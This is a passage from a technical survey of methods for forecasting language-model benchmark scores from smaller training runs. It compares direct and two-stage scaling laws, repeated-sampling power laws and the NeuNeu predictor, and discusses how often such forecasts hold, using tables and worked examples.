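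They also gave a reason to expect a formula like OpenAI's. The probability of a particular answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its negative logarithm is the sum of the tokens' losses. Suppose that one answer accounts for nearly all of a model's successes, that the loss on each of its tokens falls as a power law in model size $N$, and that all these power laws have the same exponent and no irreducible part. The pass rate is then

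$$\text{pass rate} = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

Taking logarithms gives $-\ln(\text{pass rate}) = cN^{-\alpha}$, which is OpenAI's formula for a single problem, with model size in place of compute. The assumptions are strong because most programming problems have many correct solutions and some tokens are much harder to learn than others.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the pass rates of the largest. They made one forecast by fitting a single curve to the whole benchmark, and another by fitting a curve to each problem and averaging the predictions. The second method gives an ordinary average pass rate, which avoids the ambiguity of an average logarithm. When the small models solved a problem too rarely to fit a curve, they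 predicted the loss on its reference answer and converted this loss into a pass rate, using the relation they had found on easier problems.

| Benchmark and training data | Actual pass rate | Error with one curve for the benchmark | Error with one curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | +21.3% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
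| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19.3% |

The errors are relative to the actual pass rate. Hu and colleagues report the 0.05% error in their abstract, but it must be partly luck. If an evaluator stops at two successes per problem, the average over 164 equally difficult problems is uncertain by about 5%, so even the actual pass rate is not known to within 0.05%. The forecast was also a short extrapolation, because the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times the training compute.

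The measurements of small models are more informative than the forecast. Researchers had often cited Emoji Movie, a task in which a model names a film from a string of emojis, as an example of an emergent ability. With enough samples, Hu and colleagues could detect pass rates of around 1 in 100,000, which rose steadily with model size. Performance on this task had appeared to jump because tests were too small to detect the early progress.

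### Abilities that improve faster than the formula predicts

Better measurement also revealed tasks that did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight tasks in which the solved examples follow an unusual pattern, such as dates written in an odd format. They plotted $\ln(-\ln(\text{pass rate}))$ against $\ln N$, which gives a straight line if the formula holds. On five of the tasks the line bent downwards, so the larger models improved faster than the smaller models' results had suggested. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 samples, and the shape of the line was unclear.

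Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. They showed that multi-step tasks alone can't produce it, contrary to what some researchers had proposed. If each step follows the formula with its own exponent, the steps that improve quickly produce early gains, and then the slowest step slows overall progress, so the line bends the other way.

Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving the same problem. A weak mechanism could account for the few successes of small models, while a better one, which improves faster, takes over in large models. A curve based on two such mechanisms fit their results well. The fit is weak evidence, because a more flexible curve usually fits better, each task had only 20 questions, and they did not look for the mechanisms inside the network. But if they are right, a forecast can fail despite careful measurements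 and an excellent fit, because the small models are not yet using the mechanism that large models will rely on.

### Public tests over larger gaps in compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested a similar formula on much larger models at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted

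$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is the average score on a benchmark. Because they averaged before taking the logarithm, their forecasts convert directly into ordinary scores. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the curve to runs with up to $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much.

On HumanEval, the average error was 1.7 percentage points, or 5.1% of the score. On LBPP, another set of coding problems, it was 1.5 points, or 13.4%. The largest error in points was 5.6, on GSM8K. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored within five points of chance from the fit because scores that low are noisy. Their method therefore also needs models that already score clearly above chance.

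They trained their models on a mixture that was 15% code and 10% mathematics. When they trained other models only on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, scores on coding and mathematics stayed at chance at every scale they tried. A curve relating compute to coding ability therefore applies only to a particular data mixture.

Another team used the Pythia models to find out how far such forecasts can reach. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, sampled answers to 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They added an irreducible term to the formula and fitted it separately for each number of attempts $k$:

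$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = E_0(k) + \frac{C_0(k)}{C^{\alpha(k)}}$$

They then held out the results of the models trained with the most compute and tried to predict the score of the largest. On GSM8K, with 1 or 100 attempts per problem, forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute; with 10,000 attempts, it needed models with about 1/30. At best, the error was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 5%, the prediction would fall between 3.7% and 6.7%.

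Schaeffer and colleagues also tried two other inputs. One formula used model size and training tokens separately, as the Chinchilla formula does, and fitted the existing results more closely but predicted the largest model's results no better. The other used the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution. On GSM8K, its constants hardly changed when the fit included only models with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute, though its predictions were about as accurate as those of the other formulas. That stability would be useful, but a developer would also have to forecast the large model's probability for the reference solution before training it.

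The fitted irreducible terms are poor guides to what models can eventually do, because the ceilings they imply do not apply to models trained and tested in other ways. For single attempts on GSM8K, the compute formula had an $E_0$ of about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above $e^{-2}$, or 14%. The formula with separate size and token terms had an $E_0$ of 3.87, which implies a ceiling of 2%. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the same benchmark. It had different training data, including part of GSM8K's training set, and OpenAI prompted it to write out its reasoning.

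Schaeffer and colleagues also worked out when a forecast can reasonably use compute alone. If the size and token terms have exponents $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and developers always choose the best balance between model size and tokens, the pass rate follows a power law in compute with exponent $\alpha = \beta\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)$. An unbalanced model does worse than this power law predicts. If both exponents are 0.3, for example, a model four times too large for its compute budget performs as if it had only 57% of that compute.

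### Forecasting the effect of more attempts

A model is also more likely to solve a problem if it can try many times. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper on repeated sampling, described this effect with the form of OpenAI's formula, replacing training compute with the number of attempts. It found that the logarithm of the share of problems solved at least once roughly followed a power law, though the fit was less exact than for training scaling laws.

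Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this power law is puzzling. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$, much faster than a power law. They confirmed this exponential fall on individual mathematics problems. The average failure rate across problems falls more slowly because some problems have very low pass rates and remain unsolved long after the rest are solved.

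Two imaginary benchmarks show the difference. On one, the model has a 50% chance of solving every problem. On the other, pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the average share of unsolved problems is $1/(k+1)$:

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if every pass rate is 50% | Unsolved if pass rates are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Almost none | 1.0% |

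Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if the density of problems with pass rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The hardest problems therefore determine how much repeated attempts help, and a single-attempt score contains little information about them.

The usual forecasting method fits a straight line to results for small numbers of attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies several faults in this method, including that the points on the line come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and that the power law may hold only for many more attempts than the evaluator can run. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the whole distribution of pass rates, including the share of problems with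 no successes so far. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method estimated it with about a tenth of the error.

Krajewski and colleagues used one formula to predict HumanEval performance from training compute and the number of attempts. They fitted it to smaller runs with up to 32 attempts, and its predictions beyond that range were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. They found that extra attempts help more when a model has had more training compute. A single-attempt forecast can therefore understate how much a larger model gains when users can make many attempts and check the answers automatically.

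### What the GPT-4 result supports

The extrapolation factor is the compute of the predicted model divided by that of the largest model in the fit. OpenAI's was far larger than those in the public tests:

| Forecast | Extrapolation factor | Error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, HumanEval groups | At least 1,000 | No figure published; a clear miss on one of six groups |
| Hu and colleagues, HumanEval | About 2.6 | 0.05% to 21% of the pass rate |
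| Krajewski and colleagues, HumanEval | Up to 6.7 | 5.1% of the pass rate on average |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, GSM8K | Reliable up to about 100 | About 10% of the negative logarithm |

The GPT-4 result is good evidence that a developer who controls the whole training process can forecast the average log pass rate on selected coding problems across a very large gap in compute. OpenAI may have been able to forecast across a larger gap than the Pythia analysis partly because it designed its small runs for this purpose. The Pythia analysis used checkpoints saved partway through longer runs, a practice that had already skewed Kaplan and colleagues' estimates of loss. OpenAI's choice of problems may also have helped, but without its data nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

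The GPT-4 forecast is also only one case, because all six predictions concerned the same large model and drew on the same family of small ones. An unusually good or bad training run would have shifted all six together, so six groups of problems provide much less evidence than six separately trained models would.

A forecast like this is directly useful to a company that wants to know whether a larger model will write ordinary programs more reliably. A safety team worried about something no small model has ever done has a harder problem. If a small model fails 100,000 times in a row, the team can conclude only that its pass rate is probably below about 1 in 33,000. Even if the rate were exactly 1 in 33,000, OpenAI's formula would predict a pass rate of 0.5% after a thousandfold increase in compute if $k$ were 0.1, and 52% if $k$ were 0.4. The team would have no successes from which to estimate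 $k$.

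## Methods for forecasting benchmark scores from small runs

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding results directly from training compute. Many other teams forecast in two stages, predicting a loss from compute and then a score from that loss. Loss is useful because it falls steadily even in models too small to score above chance. But the second prediction adds its own errors and can enlarge those of the first.

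### Forecasting an average over many tasks

Developers often over-train small models, meaning they train them on more text than is optimal for the compute, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had about 290 training tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Gadre and colleagues wanted a method that would work for both over-trained and optimally trained models. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public datasets (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb), and varied the number of tokens per parameter from 5 to 640.

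They begin by fitting the loss:

$$L(C,M) = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

$M$ is the number of training tokens per parameter, and $E$ is the irreducible loss. This is the Chinchilla formula with a single exponent for size and data, rewritten in terms of compute. Over-training multiplies the reducible part of the loss by a constant, but that part still falls with compute at the same rate.

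They then relate the loss to the share of questions a model gets wrong, averaged over many tasks:

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

At high loss, the error approaches $\epsilon$. As loss falls, each further drop of the same size reduces the error by slightly more than the last. To forecast a large model's error, the method puts the loss predicted by the first formula into the second.

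Fitting the loss and the error took only six models in total. The loss fit used four models with 11 million to 411 million parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and another 11-million-parameter model trained on 320 tokens per parameter. The error fit added a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The error was averaged over the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model had beaten chance by 10 points.

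The main target was a model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens of RedPajama. The forecast of its loss was off by 0.7%, and the forecast of its average error by 0.05%. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the loss forecast was off by 0.7% and the average error forecast by 3.6%.

Gadre and colleagues say their error forecast used 20 times less compute than the target run, counting all the runs in the fit together. The forecast extrapolates to about 24 times the compute of the largest single run. Neither number includes the compute for the 435 small models they trained beforehand to find good settings.

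The 0.05% relative error on RedPajama must be partly luck. It corresponds to about 0.02 percentage points, while a single different answer on one of the 17 tasks, which has only 32 questions, would move the average by 0.18 points. The same procedure had an error of 2.94% on RefinedWeb. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the RedPajama fit, the error grew to 10.64%.

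The choice of tasks seems to matter less. The prediction error was still below 3% when averaging over all 46 tasks, including many on which the models scored near chance. The method also ranked large models fairly well, with a correlation of 0.88 between the predicted and actual rankings of nine models with at least 1.4 billion parameters.

Individual tasks were much harder to predict. These are the errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, as a percentage of the true share of wrong answers:

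| Training data | 17-task average | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

If a model really gets 30% of HellaSwag's questions wrong, an 80% miss puts the forecast 24 points away from the truth.

Using more compute for the runs in the fit did not reliably improve predictions for individual tasks. For the models trained on C4, including the 1.4-billion-parameter run cut the prediction error on OpenBookQA from 96% to 17% but raised it on ARC-Easy from 0.9% to 29%. One noisy result can greatly change a curve with three free constants fitted to six data points. The formula also did not fit some tasks. The models' error rate on ARC-Easy followed it, but their error rate on a BIG-bench task about computer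 science algorithms fell in a step, and their performance on MathQA stayed near chance.

Averaging hides these differences, because a forecast that is too high on one task can offset one that is too low on another. An accurate average is therefore evidence only that larger models are better overall.

### From compute to score with real numbers

Gadre and colleagues published their fitted constants, so we can follow the RedPajama forecast through both stages. The formulas are

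$$L = 1.84 + \left(212\,M^{0.136} + 367\,M^{-0.136}\right)C^{-0.136} \qquad \text{Err} = 0.857 - 2.21\,e^{-0.715L}$$

The target model has 6.9 billion parameters and is trained on 138 billion tokens, so $M = 20$ and $C = 6ND \approx 5.7\times10^{21}$ FLOP. The term in brackets is about 563 and $C^{-0.136}$ is about 0.0011, which gives a reducible loss of 0.619 and a total loss of 2.459. At that loss, the second formula predicts an average error of 0.857 − 0.381 = 0.476, or 47.6%. With ten times the compute and the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the predicted error would be 42.8%.

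If the true loss is 1% higher than predicted, at 2.483, the average error becomes 48.3%, a difference of 0.7 points. The second curve has a shallow slope here, so a small mistake in the predicted loss changes the average error only slightly.

Curves for single tasks can be much steeper. Consider an invented four-option benchmark on which scores rise from 25% to 95% as the task loss $\ell$ falls:

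$$s(\ell) = 0.25 + \frac{0.70}{1 + e^{10(\ell - 1)}}$$

This is a logistic curve, the S-shaped function that most two-stage methods use for individual tasks. Suppose that the forecast of the task loss is too high by 0.05:

| Predicted task loss | True task loss | Predicted score | True score | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.35 | 26.3% | 27.1% | 0.8 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 60.0% | 68.6% | 8.6 |
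| 0.60 | 0.55 | 93.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |

The same mistake in the loss matters more than ten times as much in the middle of the curve as near the bottom. In general, if the first stage is off by $\delta$ and the second curve, $h$, is itself off by $e$, the error in the score is roughly

$$h'(\ell)\,\delta + e$$

where $h'(\ell)$ is the slope of the second curve. In the example the slope is greatest at a loss of 1, where a mistake of 0.01 in the loss costs about 1.75 points. The two errors can partly cancel, but a forecaster can't count on that.

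A forecast would also be most useful in the steep part, where a model goes from guessing to being fairly reliable. But the small models may provide little evidence of where that part is. If every model in the fit had a task loss above 1.3, their true scores would all be between 25% and 28%, and a few points of noise would be enough to hide where scores start to rise. The term $e$ could then be larger than anything the first stage contributes.

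### Forecasting one task at a time

Gadre and colleagues used a single loss, measured on C4 text, for all tasks. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used a separate loss for each benchmark, measured on the correct answers. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they fitted a formula that predicts the loss from model size and the number of training tokens, then a logistic curve that converts this loss into accuracy.

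A ladder of 16 small models was used to predict the benchmark scores of two much larger ones, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took about 1% as much compute as training the two targets. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model in the ladder.

On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points. Scores often fluctuated more on the benchmarks that were harder to forecast. This suggests that forecasters should check how much a small model's score varies between nearby checkpoints, because a curve through a few widely varying scores is unlikely to extrapolate well.

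Meta made a similar forecast for Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta related training compute to the normalised loss on the correct choice, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

Task loss omits the probabilities of the wrong options, so a logistic curve can work only if those probabilities follow roughly the same pattern in the large model as in the small ones.

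The choice of loss may matter less when every model has the same training data. Krajewski and colleagues compared several measures on their own models, including loss on four collections of web text, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. Nearly all had a close logistic relation to accuracy, usually accounting for more than 95% of its variation. With a fixed data mixture, these measures all improve together as compute grows, so any of them can replace the others. That would not hold for models trained on different data, for which Huang and colleagues got much weaker results from mismatched text.

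Gadre and colleagues saw the same limit in their own models. Models trained on C4 had the lowest loss on C4 text but did not make correspondingly fewer mistakes on the tasks, so the second curve, which relates loss to task error, needs a new fit for each dataset. The first curve, which forecasts loss, can also fail. C4 is filtered for English and contains little code, and forecasts of C4-trained models' loss on programming languages were often far off. Forecasts for German text were much better, with errors of at most 7.6%, even though the filter should have removed most German.

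### Going directly from compute to score

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that forecasters should predict benchmark scores directly, with a law like OpenAI's coding formula, rather than predicting loss first. They chose this formula partly for the shape of its curve. If accuracy followed an ordinary power law, it would rise fastest at the start and then level off. In their formula, the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law, so accuracy stays low at first, climbs, and then flattens as it approaches 100%. The formula has only two constants per benchmark.

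The formula starts from zero, so multiple-choice scores need an adjustment for guessing:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

If guessing yields 25%, a score of 40% is adjusted to (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. For several benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues measured the guessing level by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores. On ARC-Easy, the average was 29%. Using 29% instead of 25% changes a strong model's adjusted score only slightly, but it lowers the adjusted score of a model that gets 35% from 0.13 to 0.08.

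The coding forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues were part of a larger test with 130 training runs and 12 benchmarks. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score, and the smallest was 0.5 points, on a set of science questions called SciQ. When they applied the law to the mean of ten benchmarks, the error was 1.2 points, or 2.1%. Gadre and colleagues had also found that an average was easier to predict than individual benchmark scores.

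They also tried a "broken" scaling law, a more flexible formula with six constants that lets the slope change at one point. Its predictions were off by 2.5 points on average. Each formula was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks, so the main evidence for the simpler one is that its results are more stable when the fit includes fewer large models.

A law based on compute alone applies only to one ratio of tokens to parameters, here 20. For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues gave size and data separate terms:

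$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The fitted values for HumanEval were $A = 2985$, $\alpha = 0.3745$, $B = 1341$ and $\beta = 0.3002$. For the largest model, with 17.6 billion parameters and 357 billion tokens, the model-size and data terms are 0.435 and 0.456, which gives a pass rate of $e^{-0.891}$, or 41%. The formula can also estimate the effect of over-training. A model half that size, trained on twice as much text, needs the same training compute. Its terms are 0.564 and 0.371, which gives a predicted pass rate of 39%. The developer would lose about two percentage points, but the model would cost roughly half as much to run.

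This version's predictions were off by an average of 1.8 points, or 6.4% of the score, on runs that were larger or more over-trained than those used in the fit.

Like OpenAI's formula, the direct law has no ceiling below 100%. Adding one improved some forecasts. On HellaSwag, the fitted ceiling was 91%, and the forecast error fell from 3.7% to 1.0% of the score. On WebQS, a set of factual questions, the fitted ceiling was 51%, which Krajewski and colleagues consider unlikely to be correct. Their models still scored far below the highest achievable score on that benchmark, so there was little data to estimate it from.

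The ceiling test also shows how much the prediction error can depend on fitting details. For LBPP, one of the two coding benchmarks, the estimated ceiling was 100%, which makes the new formula identical to the old one, yet the error fell from 13.4% to 6.2%. Krajewski and colleagues used a different fitting procedure for the version with a ceiling, and that change alone may explain the drop.

### Do two stages make forecasts worse?

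Krajewski and colleagues' main argument against two-stage forecasts is that errors compound: mistakes in predicting the loss pass through the second curve, which can amplify them. They tested this by fitting both kinds of forecast to the same small runs and comparing predictions for the large ones:

| Method | Average miss in points | Average miss relative to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
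| Direct, broken scaling law | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two-stage, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two-stage, logistic curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.4% |

The two-stage methods also needed larger models in the fit before their misses reliably fell below 10%.

This is good evidence that a direct law can do better, but the direct laws' averages cover only five benchmarks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. All five are multiple-choice, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for coding or mathematics. A two-stage forecast of a coding score would also need a suitable loss, and Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which one to use when the model has to write its answer.

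Errors that compound across the two stages may not explain the whole gap between two-stage and direct forecasts. On ARC-Challenge, the two-stage logistic method fitted the small runs better than the broken scaling law did but predicted the large ones worse, as compounding would cause. Averaged over the benchmarks, however, the simple direct law fitted even the small runs better than either two-stage method. Some of the two-stage error could therefore come from curves that fitted the small runs poorly.

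Bhagia and colleagues got the opposite result. When they predicted accuracy in one step from model size and data, the error was over 30 percentage points, far worse than with their two-stage method.

The two teams tested their forecasts under different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, left out runs that scored within five points of chance and extrapolated by a factor of less than seven. The ladder was used to predict models with 80 and 200 times the compute of its largest member, trained on roughly 400 to 570 tokens per parameter. To extrapolate that far with a one-step formula, researchers have to estimate the whole S-shaped curve from models that may have covered only its lower part.

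A small model whose accuracy is at chance still provides a useful measurement of task loss, so it can help to fit the first curve of a two-stage method. Fitting the direct law means discarding that model. But a two-stage method with a logistic curve has at least six or seven constants to estimate, against two for the direct law, and with few or noisy runs the extra constants make the forecast less accurate. The better choice probably depends on how far the forecast extrapolates and whether the small models already score clearly above chance. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the two methods on the same models over a wide range of extrapolation factors.

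### Forecasting the rest of a training run

All these methods assume a formula for the curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to predict the curve. Their predictor, NeuNeu, uses the first 20% of a model's training run to forecast its benchmark scores for the remaining 80%.

NeuNeu receives a language model's past scores on a benchmark and the amount of compute between them. For example, if the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 60% after one unit of compute, a user can ask for a prediction of its accuracy five units later. NeuNeu also receives the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Hu and colleagues expected these to help predict scores, because an average hides differences between tokens.

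NeuNeu was trained on public records of 144 training runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 datasets. With 66 benchmark tasks, this gave 9,504 curves. It was then tested on runs that were not in its training data, including repeat runs with a different random starting point, models trained on C4, the Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model that is not a standard transformer.

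NeuNeu's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert average loss into accuracy. The improvement was especially large on HellaSwag, where the average error fell from 4.0 points to 0.5. NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast. Ranges designed to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6% of them. These ranges help a developer decide whether a disappointing forecast is reliable enough to justify stopping a run.

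Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But they also fitted one curve per task to runs on many different datasets, although the relation between loss and score changes with the data. This favoured NeuNeu, which could use the particular model's earlier scores to adjust its forecast.

A version of NeuNeu that used only past scores achieved about 90% of the full version's improvement over the logistic curves, and the token probabilities supplied the rest. Replacing the individual token probabilities with their average did no better than using past scores alone. The individual probabilities therefore contain some information about ability that the average discards, but in this test a model's past scores on a task predicted its later scores much better.

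NeuNeu can forecast scores on tasks that were not in its training data. Hu and colleagues held back 13 of the 66 tasks, and NeuNeu still forecast these more accurately than logistic curves fitted to them. It needs early scores on the task from the run being forecast, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, or which of two runs to continue, but it can't forecast a model's scores before training begins. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end up better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. Hu and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice tasks.

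### How far the forecasts reach

The published errors look similar, but they come from different kinds of forecast:

| Method | What it predicts | Extrapolation factor | Average or typical miss | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues, two-stage | Mean error over 17 tasks | About 24 for the main target | 0.05% to 2.94% of the error rate, depending on the dataset | Training data and recipe |
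| Bhagia and colleagues, two-stage | Accuracy on each of eight benchmarks | About 80 and 200 | Within 2 points on four, 6.9 points on the others | Training data and recipe |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct | Score on each of 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 | 2.0 points | Data mixture, recipe and, in the simplest version, tokens per parameter |
| Hu and colleagues, NeuNeu | Later accuracy in the same run on 66 tasks | Up to 5 | 1.99 points | The run itself, whose early scores it needs |

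An average error of 2 points is a better result when extrapolating by a factor of 200 than by a factor of 5, because the score has had more room to change. Apple's HumanEval formula implies that the pass rate rises from about 29% to 41% across the test's 6.7-fold range. The direct law missed by an average of 1.7 points on HumanEval, so it captured most of the change, which was only about 12 points.

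OpenAI's factor of at least 1,000 for GPT-4 is five times the largest in the table and about 150 times Apple's. Academic teams rarely test such distances, partly because training the large model to check the forecast is expensive. Another reason is that very small models score too low to give usable results. According to the same formula, a model with a thousandth of the compute of Apple's largest would have a HumanEval pass rate of about 6%, barely above the cutoff Krajewski and colleagues used to exclude noisy results. Smaller models would be excluded, leaving no scores to fit. OpenAI got around this by drawing many samples on selected problems.

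The forecasts by Gadre and colleagues show the same bottleneck within a single method. They could predict the loss of their 6.9-billion-parameter model from runs that each used at most about 1/280 of its compute, but they needed a run with about 1/24 of its compute to predict its average benchmark error.

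## How often the forecasts hold

Most published forecasts of benchmark scores concern tasks on which scores rise steadily as models grow. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues asked how common such tasks are. They reanalyzed the results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 104 models on 46 tasks, including the 29 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had left out of their main average.

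### What counts as predictable

For each task, Lourie and colleagues compared the models' scores with their loss on held-out text and checked whether the points lay close to a curve of the form

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $x$ is the loss and $y$ the score. They call this linear scaling because the curve becomes a straight line when $y$ is plotted against $e^{cx}$. Gadre and colleagues had used the same shape for their average error. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted it closely.

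The forecasts failed in five ways on the other 28 tasks. On some tasks, scores got worse as loss fell (inverse scaling). On others, scores improved but scattered widely around the trend. Scores on nonmonotonic tasks, such as Commonsense QA's questions about everyday knowledge, changed direction. Scores on trendless tasks showed no relation to loss, as with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in a second collection of models that Lourie and colleagues examined. On breakthrough tasks, scores stayed flat and then climbed along an S-shaped curve. The BIG-bench task about computer science algorithms roughly fits this pattern, because its error rate fell in a step.

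### Changing the text or the test

To compare models trained on different data, a researcher has to measure their loss on a common text, and there is no obviously right choice. Lourie and colleagues tried C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages. The choice changed which training data seemed better:

| Task | Text used to measure loss | Training data with the higher score at a given loss |
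|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | C4 | No difference |
| HellaSwag | Code | C4, by a wide margin |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | C4 | RedPajama |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | Code | C4 |

The contents of the datasets probably explain this. RedPajama includes a good deal of code and C4 very little, so a model trained on C4 has a high loss on code even if it handles prose well. Its scores then look good for its loss. But the scores don't depend on which text is used to measure loss, so a developer choosing between two datasets would do better to compare scores at equal training compute.

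The same task can also scale differently in a different set of models. The second collection of models came from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Lourie and colleagues took 200 of its checkpoints, measured their loss on C4 and compared the two collections on the ten tasks they shared. Three behaved differently. MMLU scores rose in both collections, but the curves differed in shape and noise. Commonsense QA was nonmonotonic in the older collection but followed a clean scaling law in the newer one. The third task, BoolQ, shows that a task can look trendless only because the models' losses are too similar. It showed no trend in the DataDecide models, whose losses covered too narrow a range, but a trend emerged in the older models, whose losses varied more.

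The two projects used some of the same training datasets but differed in network design, prompts, number of solved examples and answer format. They also used different numbers of answer options for Commonsense QA. Lourie and colleagues left out Social IQa, another shared task, because the testing software used for the older results had wrong answers in its key.

### How much weight the 39% can bear

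The criterion is strict in that it counts every S-shaped curve as a failure. Two-stage methods often use such curves, which can work if some of the small models fall on the rising part. Lourie and colleagues argue that an S-shaped curve is hard to extrapolate, which is true when all the small models fall on the flat part. They give no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so another researcher might classify borderline tasks differently.

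The criterion is also lenient because it tests whether one curve describes all the models at once, and a curve can do that without giving a good forecast. Gadre and colleagues' formula described ARC-Easy well, but their forecast for the large C4-trained model on that benchmark missed by 29%. Lourie and colleagues write in the published abstract that "predictable scaling" occurs 39% of the time. The wording in an earlier version, "close fit to linear scaling laws", describes what they measured more accurately.

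The models were also small. Three had 6.9 billion parameters, and the rest had at most 1.4 billion. For 29 of the 46 tasks, no 154-million-parameter model beat chance by 10 points. A task can't show steady improvement if nearly every model tested is guessing, even if larger models would do better. This probably explains many of the 28 failures but not all of them, since Commonsense QA failed even though at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance on it by 10 points.

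Some of the rest must be noise. One task in the collection has only 32 questions, so the measured score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. More questions or repeated training runs might reveal a steady trend on some of these tasks.

The 39% rate can't be generalized to other tasks, because the 46 tasks all come from one testing package and are not a random sample. Even if they were, the plausible range would be about 26% to 54%. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects they reused may share unknown biases. They describe downstream scaling laws as unreliable "under current practice" and think better techniques might fix this, as better techniques did for neural networks that were once very hard to train.

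Better tuning might improve the forecasts. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues varied how many combinations of training settings, such as learning rate, they tried at each model size. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, the best runs showed no usable scaling law for loss. With 64 the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Gadre and colleagues had tuned their small models at 20 tokens per parameter and reused those settings for every other ratio and dataset.

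But tuning is unlikely to explain much of the 39%, because the test relates each model's score to the loss it reached. A badly tuned model has a higher loss and, if loss determines ability, a correspondingly lower score, so it stays on the curve. Poor tuning is more of a problem for forecasts that start from compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* still treats downstream scaling laws as unreliable.

### Why Apple's researchers concluded the opposite

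Krajewski and colleagues presented their direct law as a challenge to the view that benchmark scores are unpredictable, and their forecasts missed by only 2 points on average. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46 from a testing package | 12 popular benchmarks |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 17 billion parameters |
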